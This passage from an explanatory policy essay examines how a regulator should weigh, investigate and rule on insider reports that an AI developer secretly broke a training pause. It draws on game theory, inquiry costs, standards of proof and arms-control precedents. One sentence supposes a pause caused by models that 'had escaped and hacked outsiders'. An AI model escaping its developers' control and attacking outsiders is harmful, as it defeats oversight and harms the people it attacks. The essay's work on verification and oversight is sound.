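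If the regulator sometimes inspects without a report, the threat becomes expensive. An inspection may arrive even though the insider stayed silent, and the developer then pays for the breach that inspectors find and for the punishment it promised. That punishment might mean losing a good engineer or fighting a lawsuit. (The developer has to carry it out, because in the model it commits to the threat in advance.)

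In this invented case, the developer gains 19 points from a forbidden run and loses 40 if an inspection finds it. The insider gains 20 points if a report leads to an inspection. The developer loses two points for each point of punishment. The last two columns give the developer's average loss from breaking the pause, with and without a threat.

| Inspections after a report | Inspections without a report | Threat needed | Loss with the threat | Loss without it |
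|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 100% | 20% | 25 | 18 | 40 |
| 50% | 20% | 33 | 21 | 20 |
| 10% | 4% | 33 | 4.3 | 4 |

In the first row, the developer threatens the insider, breaks the pause and keeps all 19 points. Inspecting 20% of the time when there is no report cuts the developer's gain to one point.

In the third row, the regulator acts on only half of the reports, yet the developer no longer gains from the breach, because it loses at least 20 points whatever it does. An inspection is now 2.5 times as likely after a report as without one, down from five times. A silent insider is therefore not much safer than one who reports, so the developer needs a heavier threat, which would hurt the developer more to carry out. The regulator could stop the breach without help from insiders, but it would have to inspect about 48% of the time.

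The third row also gives the insider some deniability. Suppose insiders report 30% of broken pauses. If the regulator inspects only after reports, a developer that sees an inspector knows that someone talked. If the regulator instead inspects 50% of the time after a report and 20% of the time without one, the developer can be only 52% sure.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel turn this into a rule for regulators that don't know how common violations are or how frightened insiders may be. The regulator should first raise the rate of inspections without a report, relative to the rate after one, until insiders start filing reports. It should then increase both rates in the same proportion.

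The fourth row of the table shows the starting point. At rates of 10% and 4%, the developer loses slightly more by threatening the insider than by letting them report, so the insider speaks up. The developer still breaks the pause, because it gains 19 points and loses only 4. When the regulator multiplies both rates by five, as shown in the third row, the developer stops breaking the pause. The number of reports then falls, which must be because there are fewer breaches. Fear can't be the reason, because the ratio between the two rates hasn't changed and neither has the threat needed to silence an insider.

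This reasoning holds even if some reports are dishonest. Chassang and Padró i Miquel allow for malicious monitors who want an honest agent to be inspected. If the ratio stayed the same, these monitors would behave the same way at both levels of enforcement, so the fall in reports gives a minimum for the number of earlier violations.

An AI regulator couldn't follow the rule literally. To compare the number of reports, it would need many more cases than the few pauses of 2026. It would also struggle to justify ignoring a detailed report of dangerous training because of a random draw. The developer has to know and believe the inspection rates, or they won't influence its decision.

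The regulator can apply the principle in a milder way. The developer in the model reacts only to what it can see, so the regulator can follow up every report with checks the developer doesn't notice, such as a request to the electricity company. It could make its visible checks on a fixed schedule, say by visiting every paused developer every two weeks, if the benefit justifies the burden on honest companies. It would then save its questions about R7 for the next visit and ask them alongside its routine ones, so that a report would change what the inspectors looked for without changing when they came.

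Waiting for a scheduled visit gives the developer time to delete logs. To prevent this, the regulator could require every developer to keep its job logs, saved models and approval messages from the first day of a pause, before anyone has reported anything.

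## What does a false alarm cost, and when is an inquiry worth opening?

A false alarm is an investigation into an untrue claim. A regulator could avoid false alarms entirely only by ignoring every report, but fully investigating every report would put many innocent developers through an expensive ordeal. To decide which reports to investigate, the regulator has to compare the harm an inquiry might do with the harm a hidden training run might do.

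### The bill for one inquiry

The table shows the cost of a full inquiry into R7, the alleged run on 8,000 chips in the earlier hypothetical example. All the figures are invented except the price of computing.

| Cost | Who bears it | $ million | Arises if the developer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' time | The regulator | 0.4 | Guilty or innocent |
| Lawyers, and engineers who search for records | The developer | 3.0 | Guilty or innocent |
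| Three days of interrupted computing | The developer | 1.6 | Guilty or innocent |
| Exposure of trade secrets | The developer | 5 | Innocent |
| Lost customers and reputation | The developer | 11 | Innocent |
| Less attention for the next report | The public | 4 | Innocent |

Rental prices show what an idle cluster costs, because they are what someone would pay to use the chips. In mid-October, customers of specialised AI cloud companies paid $2.74 an hour to rent an Nvidia H100 chip, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At those prices, 8,000 idle chips cost about $530,000 to $680,000 a day, and stopping 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost roughly $200 million to $250 million. Newer chips rent for more, so a leading developer would probably lose more.

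Investigators can do most of an inquiry without stopping any chips. They can copy job logs and read meters while the cluster keeps working, and should ask for a halt only if continued work would overwrite evidence. A delayed product can cost far more than idle chips. In the earlier invented example, the model would have earned $40 million a week, so a three-week delay puts $120 million of sales at risk. Leaving R7's chips idle for those three weeks would cost $11 million.

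The $5 million for trade secrets could stand for a 1% chance of a leak that costs $500 million. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its plan for verifying a halt to AI development. A leak could hurt the public as well as the company, for example if someone stole the weights of a dangerous model. Investigators can reduce the risk by reading records at the developer's office and taking away only the relevant ones.

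Damage to reputation depends mostly on who hears about the inquiry. The regulator should avoid Renault's mistake of declaring people guilty on television before anyone had properly checked the evidence. If a developer's share price falls for a week and recovers, the people who sold lose roughly what the buyers gain, so the regulator shouldn't count the whole fall as a cost. Customers who leave for good are a lasting loss to the company.

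The last harm in the table comes later. A regulator that has just been embarrassed by a false alarm might set aside the next insider's report, as prosecutors in the Hamburg experiment sometimes did, even though that report might be true.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the developer broke its pause. An inquiry costs c whatever it finds. If there was a violation, the inquiry detects it with probability d, which brings a benefit b. If there wasn't, the inquiry does extra harm f to an innocent developer. On average, opening the inquiry is worthwhile if

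p × d × b − (1 − p) × f − c is greater than 0

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p × (d × b + f) is greater than c + f

and so the regulator should open an inquiry if

p is greater than (c + f) ÷ (d × b + f)

Only the ratios between the costs and benefits matter, so any unit works. With a unit of $5 million, the first three rows of the table add up to c = 1 and the last three to f = 4. If the inquiry would detect a real violation 80% of the time and detection is worth $250 million, then d = 0.8 and b = 50. The threshold is 5 ÷ 44, or about 11%.

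The single insider's report in the earlier example raised the probability to 44%, well above the threshold. An inquiry would then be worth about $72 million on average, even though more than half of such reports are false. Of the nine combinations of prior and false-report rate calculated earlier, only the least favourable, at 7%, falls below the threshold.

Some people might object to counting a guilty developer's legal bills and idle chips as a cost, since it brought them on itself. Moving them from c to f lowers the threshold only from 11.4% to 11.1%. The benefit of detection and the harm to the innocent make much more difference:

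| Benefit of detection | No extra harm to the innocent | $20 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 13% | 42% | 75% |
| $250 million | 2.5% | 11% | 35% |
| $1 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 12% |

The benefit of detecting a breach, b, is the hardest number to estimate. It includes the harm avoided by stopping the run or the model it produced, and the deterrent effect on other developers. A forbidden run matters more if the company paused because its models had escaped and hacked outsiders than if it paused for two weeks to install better monitoring. If d × b is smaller than c, the threshold is above 100%, and the regulator shouldn't investigate even if it is certain there was a breach.

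With the payoffs of the Hamburg experiment, the same formula gives a threshold of two-thirds, which is why the prosecutors there were so cautious. An AI regulator has good reason to act on weaker evidence if a hidden training run could do much more harm than an unnecessary inquiry.

The formula gives no value to clearing an innocent developer, which makes the threshold too high. A credible finding that a company kept its pause could reassure its customers and might persuade a competitor not to abandon its own pause. The formula also leaves out the chance that the inquiry wrongly finds a violation, but this omission makes the threshold too low.

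### Cheap checks first

A quiet desk check, in which officials only collect records from companies other than the developer, has a much lower threshold. Suppose it costs $250,000, harms nobody and leads officials to detect 30% of real violations. Then c = 0.05, f = 0 and d = 0.3, and the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 15, or about 0.3%.

That figure is a little too low, because a power reading or an invoice can't prove a breach and the follow-up costs money too. Suppose 30% of guilty developers and 2% of innocent ones produce a suspicious result. Suppose also that every suspicious result leads to a full inquiry, which detects 80% of the violations that reach it. The desk check is then worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above about 1.3%. That is below the 5% prior in the earlier example and the 3.6% that remained when nobody had reported anything, so the regulator could justify a desk check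 on every paused developer without waiting for an insider. Checking every developer would also help to hide an insider who does come forward.

An inquiry can go through three stages, each with its own threshold (the figures are again invented, in units of $5 million):

| Stage | What the regulator does | c | f | d | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk check | Gets records from electricity, cloud and chip companies | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
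| Demand to the developer | Requires a written declaration, job logs and approvals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Site visit | Interviews staff, copies storage records, repeats some of the jobs | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 11% |

After each stage, the regulator should update the probability and compare it with the threshold for the next stage. These thresholds are approximate because the formula treats each stage as if it were the only one.

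At 44%, the regulator could start with a site visit, but a desk check may still save money if its result could change that decision. In the earlier example, a low power reading for the whole site lowered the probability from 44% to 12%, which is still slightly above the 11% threshold, so the regulator would visit anyway. A useful check needs evidence about the particular hall, such as the landlord's meter readings combined with a cloud company's record of which machines were running.

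Suppose these records lead the regulator to drop 60% of the false reports and 5% of the true ones. The table applies these rates to the 34 reports in the earlier example, of which 15 were true.

| | Site visit for every report | Desk check first |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent developers visited | 19 | about 8 |
| Real violations detected | 12 | 11.4 |
| Total costs | $550 million | $270 million |
| Benefits minus costs | $2,450 million | $2,580 million |

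The desk check halves the costs and spares 11 innocent developers, but it misses about one more real violation in every 57 reports. The net saving is about $4 million per report.

### The cost of waiting

The best argument against investigating in stages is that evidence may disappear during the desk check, while officials are reading electricity bills. Computers delete old logs automatically, engineers overwrite saved copies of models to free up storage, and witnesses forget dates. A developer that learns about the desk check might also delete evidence on purpose.

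Even a modest rate of evidence loss can outweigh the savings from a desk check. Suppose 10% of the remaining evidence vanishes each week, and the chance of detecting a violation falls at the same rate. After a four-week desk check, a site visit would detect 52% of real violations instead of 80%. Across the 34 reports, the regulator would save $130 million by checking first but lose about $980 million in benefits. With these numbers, a desk check is worthwhile only if it takes about three days or less.

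An order to preserve records removes most of this problem, because the regulator can then take longer to decide whether to look at them. It is also cheap. If R7 saved 56 copies of a model at 10 terabytes each (an invented size), storing them at a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte would cost around $11,000 a month, which is about what R7's chips would cost in half an hour.

But an order that mentions R7 would reveal to the developer that someone had talked. The duty suggested earlier to protect the insider, which requires developers to preserve records from the first day of every pause, avoids this. Without such a duty, the regulator could send the same broad order to every paused developer at once, or it could begin with the cloud company. American federal law lets a government agency require a provider of remote computing services to keep its existing records for 90 days, renewable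 once, while the agency seeks a court order. A company that rents out AI chips probably counts as such a provider.

A preservation order can't recover a log that nobody kept, and a developer willing to lie about training may also be willing to ignore the order. But deleting records after receiving the order is much harder to explain innocently than deleting them on a normal schedule, and may itself be an offence.

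The order also doesn't stop a run that is still going. If the insider says a dangerous model is training now, waiting could let the run finish, so the regulator might have to start all three stages on the same day. If the run ended two months ago and the records are safe, the regulator can move slowly.

### The empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, news reports revealed that American intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni). A hidden reactor would have broken North Korea's 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

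NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* explains that the military crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex was also working at Kumchang-ri. The amount of earth it had dug out suggested a space large enough for a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, and some people thought the nearby dams and pipeline were for cooling a reactor. This evidence was suggestive, but a military construction crew can dig tunnels for many purposes.

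In talks with the United States in December 1998, North Korea said it used the site to store food and demanded $300 million for access. It dropped the demand for cash and, on 16 March 1999, agreed to a visit. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's account. A team of 14 arrived on 18 May and, after an initial tour, spent two days underground, crossing the tunnels several times to make sure they had covered everything. They measured and filmed the whole complex, most of which was still bare rock. They found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there or tried to hide part of it.

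The State Department concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor but could, with substantial changes, have held a plant for extracting plutonium. A second team visited a year later, and the department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) describes the tunnels as still unfinished and empty.

It is hard to say what the false alarm cost. NTI reports that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, the same sum it had first demanded in cash. The American government insisted that the food was humanitarian aid. According to the Arms Control Association, some press reports suggested that a confidential document provided for 500,000 tons in exchange for the inspections. But the United States had also pledged 500,000 tons in 1998, before any deal on access. The visit cost up to $300 million if the food was a fee, but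 very little if the United States would have sent similar amounts anyway.

The United States also agreed to help North Korea grow potatoes. The project was supposed to produce up to several hundred thousand tons over two seasons. GAO's *Foreign Assistance*, a report by Congress's auditors, puts the first harvest at only about 3,000 tons, mostly in poor condition, partly because farmers planted the seed potatoes late.

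North Korea's state news agency said the visit had put the United States "in an embarrassing position", according to the Acronym Institute. But the visit also answered a question that months of outside observation had left open, and an unanswered suspicion might have wrecked the 1994 agreement. An inquiry that finds no violation has similar value for a regulator, which is better off knowing that a pause held than suspecting that it didn't.

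The nine months between the news reports and the visit probably did little harm to the evidence. Workers could have carried equipment out, but installing and removing a reactor would have left traces in the rock. A training run leaves fewer physical traces, and someone can delete its records in minutes. An AI regulator should therefore negotiate patiently only if it has secured those records first.

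The visit also cleared only one site. In 2010, North Korea showed an American scientist a plant at its main nuclear complex for enriching uranium, another way to make material for bombs.

### Rules against abuse

The United States had to negotiate access to Kumchang-ri because no treaty gave it a right to inspect the tunnels at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, gives its members that right on one another's territory. Its *Article IX* offers a slow route and a fast one. In the slow one, a government with doubts about another can ask for an explanation, which the other must provide within 10 days. The government that asked can then request further clarification, and the treaty's Executive Council can have experts examine the available information.

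A government can also skip these steps and request a "challenge inspection" of any place in the other country, giving the information behind its suspicion. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its border. If the site's boundaries are in dispute, the team may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving before it gets inside. The inspected country can hide secrets unrelated to the treaty.

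Two rules discourage frivolous requests. The Executive Council can cancel an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused can't vote. After an inspection, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, considers making it pay some of the costs.

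Nobody has tested these rules. *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a note by the OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, confirms that no country had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Governments had instead asked for less formal missions, including ones in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

States have had occasions to use the right. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection after the chemical attack at Douma in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. Fear of a veto or of the expense is unlikely to explain why no state has ever made a request, since a veto needs 31 votes within 12 hours and a government can afford the costs of an inspection. The political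 consequences probably matter more, because the accuser has to make a formal accusation, share some of its evidence and risk the kind of humiliation that North Korea inflicted in 1999.

Disuse also has practical effects. The OPCW still trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but by May 2025, 51 of the 193 member countries had not named the border points where a team could enter. Another 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. A regulator that routinely visits paused developers would keep such arrangements working, and its arrival wouldn't amount to an accusation.

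The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Its inspection rules, in *Article X*, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, differ from those for chemical weapons:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A member's stated concern | Credible information, including from whistleblowers |
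| Council's role | Three-quarters can stop an inspection | A majority must approve one |
| Access | 12 hours' notice before arrival, then possibly days of waiting | Within 24 hours of the call for an inspection |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each member's territory, unless a majority of the council changes it |
| Cost of abuse | May fall on the accuser | Not specified |

The draft makes an inspection harder to start because a majority of the council must approve it. This matters especially at first, when Scher and colleagues expect the council to have only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to vote yes, and *Article X* doesn't exclude the accused country from the vote, so either could block an inspection of itself.

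The 24-hour deadline for granting access makes more sense for hardware than for data. Under the draft, officials can watch the site while they wait, and search people and vehicles as they leave. The wider agreement forbids anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide outside monitored facilities, so inspectors will often be looking for chips that shouldn't be there, and moving thousands of chips unseen in a day would be difficult. Watching the site helps little when inspectors need to find out whether a known cluster was used to change a model's weights last month, because someone inside could delete the records without leaving.

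A limit of 20 inspections a year protects an innocent country from repeated harassment. At the invented figure of $25 million per false alarm, the country would lose at most $500 million a year. The limit also means that each inspection leaves one fewer for other sites. If the agency had credible reports about 60 sites in one country, it should inspect the 20 where an inspection would do the most good, even if all 60 were above the 11% threshold. A few planted reports could waste some of the 20 inspections, which makes a desk check before each one more valuable.

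A regulator dealing with individual developers could borrow the practice of charging for abuse, but only for some accusers. A competitor that openly files a baseless complaint can pay for the inquiry it caused. An engineer couldn't, and the threat of a bill would discourage honest insiders who were unsure of what they had seen. The chemical weapons treaty usefully distinguishes abuse from good-faith error, since an accuser risks paying only if it abused its right to request an inspection.

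## When is the claim confirmed, refuted or left open?

An inquiry into R7, the alleged run in the earlier hypothetical example, can end in four ways. The investigators may find that forbidden training took place, that it didn't, that the evidence is inconclusive, or that the training happened but the pause allowed it. Police departments sort complaints about officers similarly, and the table adapts the terms in *IAOP Findings Definitions* (2026), from Boston's Office of Police Accountability and Transparency.

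| Finding | Boston's term | What it could mean for R7 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Sustained | R7 trained a covered model between 9 and 23 March, without an approved exception |
| Refuted | Unfounded | The chips were running an evaluation, and the weights never changed |
| Unsubstantiated | Not sustained | The job logs are gone and the witnesses disagree |
| True but no violation | Exonerated | R7 trained a model no more capable than those already on sale |

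Boston police need "clear and convincing evidence" to call a complaint unfounded. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* explains that this standard means "highly probable". Investigators who merely fail to prove a complaint have to call it "not sustained", which doesn't clear the officer.

The City of Salisbury (2021), in Maryland, also has a category called "policy failure", for allegations that are true but describe conduct that followed the department's policy. It would suit claims made under a badly worded pause, such as one that let a developer replace a large training run with many small ones. The regulator could press for better terms but would have no breach to punish.

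### How sure does the regulator have to be?

The regulator should be surer before a decision that would do more harm if it were wrong, or that it couldn't easily reverse.

A regulator can demand records with very little confidence that a violation has occurred. In the 1940s, the Federal Trade Commission told a group of salt producers to show that they were still obeying an order to stop certain pricing practices, though it had no evidence that they weren't. Two companies refused, calling the demand a fishing expedition. The US Supreme Court upheld the demand in *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), reasoning that an agency can investigate a possible violation "even just because it wants assurance that it is not" happening. The demand only had to be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. But those companies were under a court order, and a regulator checking a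 voluntary pause would first have to identify a law that the developer might have broken.

A full inquiry costs more, which is why the threshold in the earlier example was about 11%. An emergency order to stop a run may need stronger evidence than an inquiry but weaker evidence than a fine, because the regulator can lift the order later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows urgent measures against an AI developer before formal proceedings begin. These measures require a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that would be sufficient if nobody answered it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

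American agencies generally have to show that a violation is more likely than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. After the Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred a fund manager named Steadman from working with investment advisers, he argued that such a severe penalty required clear and convincing evidence. A US Supreme Court majority disagreed in *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981), because Congress had chosen the lower standard for formal agency hearings.

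*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports what percentages 124 American judges attached to these phrases:

| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | 42% |
| Probable cause | An arrest or search | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's legal rights | 73% |
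| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% |

The judges disagreed widely about reasonable suspicion and much less about reasonable doubt. Requiring 50% confidence before finding a breach implies that a false finding and a missed breach are equally bad. Requiring 73% implies that a false finding is nearly three times as bad, and requiring 90% implies that it is nine times as bad.

Publishing a finding that the developer broke its pause should probably require clear and convincing evidence, even where the law would accept less. If the finding is wrong, a court can't restore lost customers the way it can refund a fine. The developer should also have a chance to respond before publication.

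A penalty may require proof of more than the breach itself. If the regulator is 96% sure of a breach, and 70% sure that the executive who announced the pause would have known about it, it is only 67% sure that the executive lied. That could support a civil penalty for a knowingly false statement, but not a criminal conviction.

Some judges distrust such figures. In 2004, a Washington appeals court overturned a robbery finding that rested on one eyewitness, who had rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The dissenting judge called attempts to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". A regulator can use percentages to check its own reasoning, but its published findings should rest on the records and testimony.

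### From 44% to an answer

In the earlier example, one insider's report raised the probability of a breach from 5% to 44%. The rest of the example adds power records, an account of chip-hours and a second witness.

The ratios for power come from the earlier example, and the others are invented too. Suppose a chip-hour account shows a large gap in five out of six broken pauses and one out of six kept ones. A gap then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and a balanced account has a ratio of 0.2. Suppose also that a second witness with separate first-hand knowledge confirms the run in 60% of broken pauses and 15% of kept ones, a ratio of 4. If everything points towards a breach, the sequence is:

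| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a breach | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider's report | | 0.79 | 44% |
| Busy site | 1.36 | 1.07 | 52% |
| Unexplained chip-hours | 5 | 5.4 | 84% |
| Second witness | 4 | 21 | 96% |

If the records point the other way, it is:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a breach | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider's report | | 0.79 | 44% |
| Quiet site | 0.17 | 0.13 | 12% |
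| Balanced account | 0.2 | 0.03 | 3% |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others once we know whether there was a breach. Suppose the accountant had no count of the chips in use and estimated the chip-hours by dividing the power meter's energy reading by the power one busy chip draws. If the meter reads too high, that one error makes the site look busy and also produces a gap in the account.

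In the worst case, the gap adds no information to the meter reading, so its ratio is 1 instead of 5. The probability then stays at 52% after the account and rises to 81% instead of 96% after the second witness. But the account also uses the developer's list of jobs, which is new information, so the real ratio may be between 1 and 5. A ratio of 2 would make the final probability 90%. In the other sequence, a balanced account that added no information would leave the probability at 12% instead of 3%.

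If the second witness was also only repeating a rumour, the ratio is about 1.14, as in the earlier example, and the 96% falls to 55%. The regulator would then have four pieces of evidence but know little more than it did after the first.

Even separate records can have the same innocent cause. An evaluation that someone forgot to log could keep the site busy, leave a gap in the account and mislead both witnesses. The investigator should look for evidence that an evaluation wouldn't produce. If the storage records contain 56 copies of the model, saved six hours apart and each with different weights, R7 was training. The regulator can then confirm the breach, unless the pause's terms or a genuine approval from before 9 March allowed the run.

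### Why disproof takes more evidence

Those 56 copies could prove a breach even if the regulator had inspected no other building. But no single log can prove that a developer did no forbidden training, because the run might have happened elsewhere.

The 3% in the second sequence holds only if the right site was checked. In the earlier example with five possible sites, a quiet meter and a balanced account at one of them would lower the probability of a breach only from 44% to 39%.

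A good refutation of the claim about R7 would contain:

- a list of jobs that accounts for nearly every chip-hour in the second hall from 9 to 23 March
- readings from the landlord's meter, or another outside record, that match the times on the list
- results from the work the chips were really doing, and a successful repeat of a sample of it
- similar evidence for every other site, owned or rented, that had enough chips for the run
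- an explanation of what the insider saw, and the records that the insider said would prove the claim wrong
- an estimate of the smallest run that these checks could have missed

Finding the old model's weights unchanged wouldn't refute the claim, because training can save the new weights in a different file.

### Missing records and refusals

Missing logs count against a developer only if a developer that broke the pause would be more likely to have lost them than one that kept it. If the company deletes all its logs after 30 days and the regulator asks for them after 60, they will be gone whether or not training continued, so the probability stays at 44%. It would be more suspicious if the logs from all the other halls survived. If that happened in, say, 20% of broken pauses and 1% of kept ones (invented numbers), the ratio would be 20 and the probability would rise to 94%.

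American federal courts also consider why electronic records disappeared. Their rule, reprinted by the e-Discovery Team, a website about electronic evidence, covers records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. A court can presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party only if the party intended to keep them from the other side. If the party was careless, the court can only repair the harm to the other side. A regulator could make the same distinction, and the preservation duty suggested earlier would leave fewer innocent explanations for missing records.

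A developer can have an innocent reason to refuse too, because source code and model weights are valuable secrets and it has good grounds not to hand over copies. It has much less reason to withhold a list of which chips were busy, particularly if an outside expert could read the list at the developer's office. The regulator should offer such an arrangement before it draws any conclusion from a refusal. If the developer rejects every confidential way of answering, the regulator has more reason to be suspicious.

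The European Commission can ask a company to justify its claims of secrecy for each document, provide a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

The European Commission can also punish a refusal without deciding whether R7 took place. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the developer must supply and by when, and the fines for a misleading answer. Under *Article 101*, those fines also apply to a developer that ignores the request. The regulator should publish obstruction as a separate finding, because a developer can obstruct an inquiry without having broken its pause.

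### Iraq's missing records

Iraq hid weapons from United Nations inspectors and then destroyed the evidence that it had got rid of them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, supervised by an inspection body called UNSCOM. Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and secretly kept another 85, along with all its biological weapons. In March 1992, it admitted keeping some banned weapons but claimed it had destroyed them the previous summer.

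UNSCOM's account, on the website of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), quotes a letter in which Iraq conceded that "no written and no visual records were kept". Iraq did produce a document about 15 missile warheads it said it had destroyed at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but an aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads there and no sign of destruction. Iraq also gave a false date for destroying some missile launchers and coached its staff to support the story until August 1997. Some of its other statements turned out to be correct.

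Britain's Iraq Inquiry reports that UNSCOM could not account for about 16,000 empty munitions and 550 filled with mustard agent, mainly because of the secret destruction. In February 2003 Hans Blix, who led the next inspection body, UNMOVIC, warned the Security Council against assuming that weapons still existed because they were unaccounted for. The United States and Britain invaded the following month. Charles Duelfer, who led the later American search for weapons, told the Senate that in his judgement Iraq had no retained stocks, according to RFE/RL, but even after the search he could not completely rule them out.

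Iraq had lied and broken the rules, so the inspectors were right to distrust it. But it was hiding its past weapons programs, and many governments wrongly concluded that it was hiding weapons it still had. An AI developer that deletes the logs from one hall may also be concealing something other than R7, such as a security failure. If 5% of honest developers would delete logs for such a reason, instead of the 1% assumed earlier, the missing logs would raise the probability of a breach to 76%, not 94%.

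UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". The regulator can reduce the risk of endless inspections by telling the developer at the start what evidence would settle the claim. UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past weapons programmes, invited inspectors in and had their declarations accepted. A developer that admits a small breach early and hands over the records may similarly find it easier to convince the regulator that there was no larger one.

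### When the evidence stays ambiguous

Baker and colleagues describe several increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspector can first ask for clarification, which may be enough if the problem is a mislabelled job. The inspector can then investigate the suspicious area more intensively, for example by re-running a larger sample of jobs from the second hall. The developer could also agree to more intrusive checks than the normal rules allow. These might begin with its own employees examining the records and end with the inspector reading its code.

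In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This would stop any run on those chips, but at a high cost, and it would not affect any chips the developer had hidden. It would also make little sense if the alleged run had already ended.

Baker and colleagues' most contentious suggestion is to impose part of a penalty, or to impose it with some probability, while the evidence is ambiguous. They want to deter developers from committing many small breaches that nobody can prove individually. If a regulator had three unrelated claims against a developer, each 44% likely to be true, the chance that at least one was true would be above 80%. But fining the developer for any one of them would punish it for something it probably didn't do, which the preponderance standard would not allow. Closer monitoring during the next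 pause would be a fairer response.

An unsubstantiated finding should list what the investigators checked and what they couldn't, so that someone can continue the work if new evidence appears. For example, an employee who was afraid to talk may be willing to after leaving the company. The European Commission can reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It generally has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

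### After the inquiry

If a developer has disproved the claim, the regulator should say plainly that the claim was false. "We found insufficient evidence" would leave customers thinking the developer might have been guilty. If the accusation was public, the regulator should publicise the result just as widely. If it wasn't, the developer should be able to choose whether anyone hears of it. The regulator should also lift any restrictions and return or delete confidential records it no longer needs.

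Whether to compensate a wrongly accused developer is a harder question. Renault compensated the men it had wrongly dismissed, but a regulator that had to pay every innocent company's legal bills might stop opening justified inquiries. The case for compensation is strongest if the regulator ordered a halt, because the developer had no choice about leaving its chips idle.

An insider who made an honest mistake should not be punished for it. EU law and California's general protection for employees both depend on whether the person had reasonable grounds for the report, not on whether investigators confirmed it. The regulator should keep the insider's name secret and watch for retaliation even after the company has been cleared, because a manager may then feel freer to retaliate.

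The insider's name could also be revealed through the developer's right to defend itself. Once the European Commission has sent its preliminary findings, it generally has to let a few outside lawyers and experts hired by the developer read the unredacted file. They may not share it with the developer, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm. The regulator should explain these rules before the insider hands anything over, and should base its findings on company records wherever it can.

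Before closing the case, an investigator should tell the insider as much of the developer's explanation as confidentiality allows. The EU regulation lets companies that build on a developer's model comment if they have filed a complaint, but it doesn't give employees that chance. The insider might notice that the developer had answered about the wrong hall, or might recognise the evaluation and see where the mistake came from. In that second case, the regulator's file on the insider should record that they saw a real job but misunderstood its purpose, so that officials don't dismiss their next report as a lie.
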